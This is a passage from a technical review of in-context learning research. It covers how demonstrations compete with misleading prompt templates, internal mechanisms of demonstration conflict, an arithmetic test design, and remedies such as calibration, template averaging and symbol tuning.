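*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses with worked solutions. Ministral-3-8B solved 87.5% of a set of mathematics problems when asked to work step by step, but only 68.1% when the prompt also included three successful solutions to other problems. The score fell to 26.5% when the researchers chose three solutions for their similarity to the query and left out problems that the model always solved. On the same test, examples raised a small Gemma-4 model's score from 67.7% to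 77.9%. Across three models and five benchmarks, examples raised the score in seven cases and lowered it in eight. The paper also reports that long contexts can cancel out the benefit of useful examples.

### Very long prompts and leftovers from earlier tasks

In the log-odds formula, each demonstration adds as much evidence as the one before, so a longer prompt can only help. Current models don't behave this way when prompts are very long. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks required learning a pattern from a long record, such as how a rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves or how a particular chess player plays.

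Performance sometimes improved up to moderate prompt lengths but declined at long ones, even though more data should have made the tasks easier. At 512,000 tokens, many of the commercial models barely beat naive strategies. Some of the weakest results came from forecasting markets and world events, where there may be little to learn, so those results are poor evidence about learning from examples. The prompts also contained no misleading instruction. Still, the decline suggests that ten thousand examples may not outweigh a bad template any better than a few hundred would.

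Examples of the wrong task can also continue to cause errors after the model sees examples of the right one. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict linear and quadratic functions, then gave them up to 20 examples of one followed by up to 20 of the other. More linear examples at the start led to larger errors on the quadratic function. Adding quadratic examples reduced the error, but by less and less.

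This isn't necessarily a flaw in the networks' reasoning, because no training sequence had switched functions halfway. Even an ideal predictor for that data would have tried to fit one function to the whole prompt. Training order also mattered. Networks trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest on quadratic queries, and those trained on a random mixture were the least robust. The networks were very small and the conflict was among demonstrations, so the results suggest a possible mechanism for language models but don't provide numerical estimates for them.

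### Labels that take over the answer

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. None of the models preferred "dog" more than 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none right when all eight were.

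An ideal predictor might well do the same, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat". Liu accepts this. A second result could also be Bayesian, although Liu argues that it can't be. When the labels were a mix of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A Bayesian predictor could infer from such a prompt that answers come from a certain list of words, even if it can't tell which word goes with which input.

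Liu also reports that larger models fixate more strongly, measuring fixation as the gap in accuracy between balanced and uniform labels. But nearly every model scored about zero with uniform labels, so the gap is little more than the model's accuracy with balanced labels, which is naturally higher for a better model.

These demonstrations overrode prior knowledge in models smaller than most of those that resisted flipped labels in Krishna Kumar's study. This is probably because a model can copy a vocabulary from the demonstrations, whereas flipped labels require it to reverse a familiar mapping. The template also had some influence. Instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points on the bare prompt, but putting the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's chat format reduced that model's gap to 18 points.

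### What happens inside the model

A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can read out what different layers contain, and they can replace or switch off individual heads to see what changes.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* applies these methods to demonstrations that contradict each other. Its arithmetic prompts use a question mark as the operator, so they contain no misleading template. The researchers changed the output of one demonstration to fit a different operation, and did something similar in a test with made-up words. Accuracy in four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters fell by 16 points on average, and by up to 58. It still fell when seven demonstrations were correct and one was wrong.

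Replacing one of eight good demonstrations with a bad one would hardly affect an ideal predictor. If each demonstration favours its own rule 2 to 1, the probability of the right rule is 99.6% with eight good demonstrations and 98.5% with seven good and one bad. In the arithmetic test, most of the answers that went from right to wrong followed the operation in the single bad demonstration (81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B), so the models weren't failing at random.

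To find out where this happens, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each operation from the model's internal activations. The classifiers could detect both the right and the wrong operation by the early-to-middle layers. When the researchers instead converted each layer's activations directly into a prediction of the operation, confident predictions appeared only in the late layers. In the last layer shown, the bad demonstration lowered the probability of the right operation from 53% to 39% and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 22%.

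The paper describes this as two phases. Some heads in the early and middle layers attend too strongly to certain positions in the prompt, so a bad demonstration in one of those positions gets too much weight. Some heads in the late layers then shift their support towards the wrong rule. Switching off a small number of either kind improved performance by more than 10%, which is evidence that they help cause the errors.

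Liu's experiments with uniform labels also suggest that the failure arises in the later layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the activations favoured "dog" almost every time in layers 9 to 11 of 16, but never by layer 14. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as with the correct labels. These small models, at least, can compute the right answer and still give a wrong one.

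Neither study involved an instruction. *Compliance versus Sensibility* (Tan, Valentino and Akhter, 2026) comes closer, testing instructions that conflict with a model's usual way of reasoning, though not with demonstrations. The models' confidence dropped during these conflicts, and the type of reasoning was detectable from the middle layers onwards. Steering the activations increased instruction-following by up to 29%.

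If models treated instructions and demonstrations only as evidence about the task, as in the log-odds formula, we might expect both to produce the same internal representation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers, then added up those heads' average outputs on a task to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task without instructions or examples in the prompt.

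The two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different heads. Of the top 20, they shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though sometimes adding the same vector twice did just as well. The formula could still hold with separate heads, because later layers could add their outputs. Davidson and colleagues never gave a model an instruction for one task and demonstrations of another, so their results don't show which task it would perform.

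They found that the two mechanisms develop at different times. Vectors from demonstrations worked well even in most models without post-training, while vectors from instructions were much more effective after post-training. In the OLMo-2 models, instruction vectors improved with supervised training and again with preference training, but hardly at all with the final reinforcement learning. Camassa and Shiller saw a similar pattern in OLMo 3.1's resistance to contrary turns, which grew with preference training but not with reinforcement learning. Post-training may therefore strengthen a model's response to instructions while leaving its response to examples largely unchanged. A newer model could then need more demonstrations than its predecessor to override a wrong instruction, even if it learns from demonstrations equally well.

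## Testing a template and reducing its pull on the answer

The published experiments cover particular models and prompts, so anyone who relies on examples to correct a template should test their own model. An arithmetic test takes fewer than 4,000 short prompts.

### A test with five templates

The test uses five templates, each with 0, 2, 8 and 32 demonstrations of addition. These are the prompts with two demonstrations:

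| Template | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Correct | `3 + 8 = 11; 9 + 5 = 14; 8 + 2 = ?` |
| Absent | `3, 8 = 11; 9, 5 = 14; 8, 2 = ?` |
| Irrelevant | `The harbour is closed on Sundays. 3, 8 = 11; 9, 5 = 14; 8, 2 = ?` |
| One wrong instruction throughout | `3 - 8 = 11; 9 - 5 = 14; 8 - 2 = ?` |
| Varying wrong instructions | `3 × 8 = 11; 9 ÷ 5 = 14; 8 - 2 = ?` |

The query has a minus sign under both wrong templates, so any difference between them must come from the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, those two templates produce the same prompt, which leaves 19 combinations. With 200 queries for each, the test needs 3,800 prompts.

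Every query must have a different answer under each competing rule. "5 - 0" is no use because the sum and the difference are both 5, and "2 - 2" is no use because the sum and the product are both 4. In their experiments with arithmetic modulo 17, Tong and colleagues used only 242 of the 289 possible pairs of numbers for the informative examples, because at least two of addition, subtraction and multiplication give the same answer for the other 47.

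The scorer should separately count sums, differences, products, quotients and answers that fit no rule, to distinguish a misled model from a confused one.

With 200 queries, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 7 points. If two such scores come from separate sets of queries, the margin for the difference between them is about 10 points, so 50% and 58% could easily reflect the same underlying rate. Testing every template on the same queries usually narrows that margin. Halving it by adding queries alone takes four times as many.

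Each query also needs a fresh random set of demonstrations. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3% when they swapped their order. If all 200 queries shared one set of demonstrations, the score could depend more on that set than on the template.

### What each view predicts

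Every language model has been trained on addition, so this test alone can't distinguish task inference from the view that examples only select known tasks. A second run should use a rule that the model has probably never been trained on, such as adding the two numbers and then adding 3. A third should repeat the first in a different layout, with line breaks instead of semicolons, for example. The table shows how often answers would follow the demonstrated rule under the purest form of each view.

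| Condition | Task inference | Selection of known tasks | Response to surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | High throughout | High throughout | About the same as with a minus sign |
| Absent or irrelevant instruction | High after a few demonstrations | High after a few demonstrations | Depends on how clearly the text separates the numbers |
| Minus sign throughout | Low at 0 and 2, high by 32 | High once the examples select addition | About the same as with a plus sign |
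| Varying wrong signs | Rises slowly, or falls | No clear prediction | About the same as with a plus sign |
| Unfamiliar rule | Rises later, but ends high | Stays low, with many plain sums | No clear prediction |
| New layout | Little change by 32 | Little change | Large change |

The earlier 64-to-1 example provides numbers for the task-inference column. With the minus sign, the probability of addition is 1.5% with no demonstrations, 6% with two, 80% with eight and almost 100% with 32. With no instruction, the probabilities for the same numbers of demonstrations are 50%, 80%, 99.6% and almost 100%. The results at two and eight demonstrations are therefore the most informative, and a test that used only 32 would miss the template's effect. A model that always gives its most probable answer would switch to addition more abruptly than these probabilities rise.

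### Demonstrations that rule out the rival

The simplest remedy is to choose examples that conflict with the template. If a template is for capitals but the writer wants largest cities, Sydney and Istanbul are better examples than Tokyo and Paris, because they are the largest cities in their countries but not the capitals, while Tokyo and Paris are both. The choice matters for a query such as the USA, where the capital is Washington but the largest city is New York.

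To apply this, a prompt writer can list the rival rules, starting with the one the template names, and work out the answer each gives for every candidate example. The writer can then keep the examples on which the rivals give the wrong answer. In the 64-to-1 case, if half the examples fit both rules, bringing the odds to even takes twelve examples instead of six.

The table gives the full results of Tong and colleagues' sport experiment and of a second task, naming a person associated with a company. Examples were "identifying" if they fit only one rule and ambiguous if they fit several.

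| Task and model | Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| Sport, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Person, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |
| Person, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
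| | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Identifying examples did better than ambiguous ones in every comparison. On the sport task, two identifying examples beat eight ambiguous ones for both models. The advantage grew with more examples only on the sport task, although Tong and colleagues say it generally does. On the person task, the larger model got worse with more examples of either kind, which their theory doesn't predict.

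The ambiguous sport examples may also have pointed the larger model to the wrong answer, if they fitted a country's most popular sport better than the intended rule. None of these prompts contained a misleading instruction, so the results show that examples that identify a rule help a model find it. They don't show how much such examples help a model override a misleading template.

A controlled experiment in the same paper suggests that uninformative examples can do some harm. Small transformers had to recognise addition modulo 17 from a mixture of identifying examples and copies of 0, 0 → 0, which also fits subtraction and multiplication. These three conditions all had eight identifying examples on average:

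| Demonstrations | Share that identify the task | Networks' error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 50% | 10.7% |
| 32 | 25% | 13.2% |

An ideal predictor would ignore the zeros. The number of identifying examples varied by chance in the two mixed conditions, but this variation accounts for only part of the increase.

This remedy depends on knowing the rivals, and some, like the difference of squares in the original minus-sign prompt, are easy to miss.

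### One wording throughout

If each demonstration has its own instruction, giving them all the same wording reduces many pieces of possibly misleading evidence to one, provided the model treats identical instructions as one piece of evidence. Deleting the instructions from the demonstrations and stating the task once at the top is safer because it doesn't depend on how the model treats repetition.

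In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-235B recovered under a constant wrong sign but not under changing ones. This direct evidence comes from a single query, so the last two templates in the test above would add a lot. A consistent template can still be wrong, and a prompt with few examples may fail to override it.

### Averaging over templates

Voronov and colleagues proposed running each query under several templates, averaging each label's probability across them, and choosing the label with the highest average. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates. With two demonstrations on SST-2, using five templates raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's average accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. Falcon 40B's accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. Running five templates takes five times as much compute as running one.

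Averaging the probabilities from several templates can give the wrong answer if one template is very bad. Suppose four templates give the right label a probability of 60% and a fifth gives it 5%. The average is 49%, so the wrong label wins a two-way choice, although a majority vote would have chosen the right one by four to one. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on 52 tasks, using eight open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging significantly reduced the spread between the best and worst formats for four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy, apparently because of single bad formats.

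They then tried majority voting on ten of the tasks with two larger models. Voting made the models more consistent, cutting the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for each. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, which probably have even less to gain from voting on ordinary changes of format. Voronov and colleagues found in early experiments that voting can also fail when there are many labels.

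Some of the remaining spread may come from how the answers were marked. For the open models, Seleznyov and colleagues found written answers more sensitive to format than a ranking of the options' probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with ranking. Hua and colleagues found written answers less sensitive for Gemma-2, but they had a second model judge them, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match. If the larger models' answers also had to match exactly, a vote could have helped partly by discarding badly formatted replies.

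Averaging across templates works when they cause different errors. If the wrong instruction is "subtract", five wordings of it will mostly produce the difference as the answer, and so will their average. Averaging can reduce the pull of a wrong instruction only if some of the templates leave it out. Seleznyov and colleagues varied only capital letters, separators, spacing and numbering, so their results don't cover wrong instructions.

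### Calibration against an empty input

A prompt can make one label more likely whatever the query says. Zhao and colleagues traced this in GPT-3 to a preference for labels that are frequent in the prompt, that appear near its end or that are common words in general. They measured the preference by replacing the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The correction divides by the result:

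answer = the label y with the largest p(y | query, prompt) / p(y | "N/A", prompt)

In their example, two labelled reviews came before the query, one negative and one positive. GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, although it should have been 50%. Suppose a real review scores 58% positive and 42% negative, so the uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing each score by the matching score for "N/A" gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is "negative". With this correction, a review has to score above 61.8% to count as positive.

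The correction produced large gains where GPT-3 had been doing badly. With four demonstrations, it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On SST-2, where the model already scored 93.6% with four demonstrations, the correction added only 0.7 points, and with eight it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

An empty prompt filled with "N/A" can itself bias the model. In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, "N/A" appears twice. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that this biases the model towards "entailment", presumably because the two texts match. Batch calibration instead divides the model's prediction by its average prediction over a batch of real inputs. Another variant replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) sets out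 the formulas together and shows that they differ only in the divisor.

In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, batch calibration did best among the methods that need no training. It raised average accuracy for all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across templates for six, with almost no extra computation. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common. When 90% of the test examples had the same label, its average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while ordinary prompting ranked 2.7.

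These methods also need a fixed list of labels and the probability of each one, which providers of commercial models don't always reveal. Some further require a batch of test inputs or access to the model's hidden states, according to *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026). *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent versions focus on single-token labels. The preference also changes with the demonstrations, so a system that picks new demonstrations for each query has to measure it every time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) considers this too computationally demanding to be practical.

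### Correcting for what the demonstrations are about

A set of demonstrations can bias a model's answers even when its labels are balanced. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J four news articles, one per topic, but chose articles that all related to business. Over a balanced test set, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34%, when it should have been about 25%.

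Their correction removes each demonstration's input from the prompt in turn and has the model label it using the other demonstrations, first as written and then with its words shuffled. The average of these predictions replaces the "N/A" prediction as the divisor. Each set of eight demonstrations needs 16 extra runs. Over 27 classification data sets, GPT-J's average macro-F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with unrelated ones, such as numbers. The method also beat other forms of calibration when the researchers permuted the labels.

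Dividing by fixed numbers can't reverse a rule, so that last result isn't an override. With two labels, it only moves the threshold between them. Suppose a model sees flipped labels but still rates every good review as more "positive" than every bad one. If half the reviews are good, no threshold can make more than 50% of its answers agree with the flipped labels. Calibration can only reveal a flipped rule that the model has already begun to follow.

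Calibration is even less suited to correcting a wrong operator. The minus sign makes 6 more probable when the query is 8 and 2, and −1 more probable when it is 6 and 7, so no single answer is too probable across all queries. Adjusting the probabilities of individual answers therefore leaves the model's preference for subtraction in place.

### Training with arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the model instead of the prompt. It fine-tunes a model on classification tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", so the model has to learn from the demonstrations which inputs go with which symbol. Wei and colleagues reported that this made models much better at following flipped labels. Unlike calibration, symbol tuning can therefore change which rule a model follows, but it requires access to the weights.

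Training on varied formats has a weaker record. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts with many layouts, using a method that takes little compute. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread in accuracy between formats fell for only one of the eight models and grew for another. When the training data came from a different domain, accuracy dropped below that of ordinary prompting. By contrast, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that robustness increased with the number of training templates per data set. One exception was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which did better with two templates than with three, probably because the third was poor. For Qwen3-8B, most of the training methods in that study gave statistically indistinguishable results.

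Neither kind of training deals directly with wrong instructions. Symbol tuning makes a model rely less on label words, but the model could still follow a misleading minus sign. It might also become too likely to follow bad examples, which was already a problem in Camassa and Shiller's conversations. A more direct approach would be to include some wrong instructions in the training data, along with demonstrations that contradict them. This worked for Nguyen and colleagues' small regression networks.
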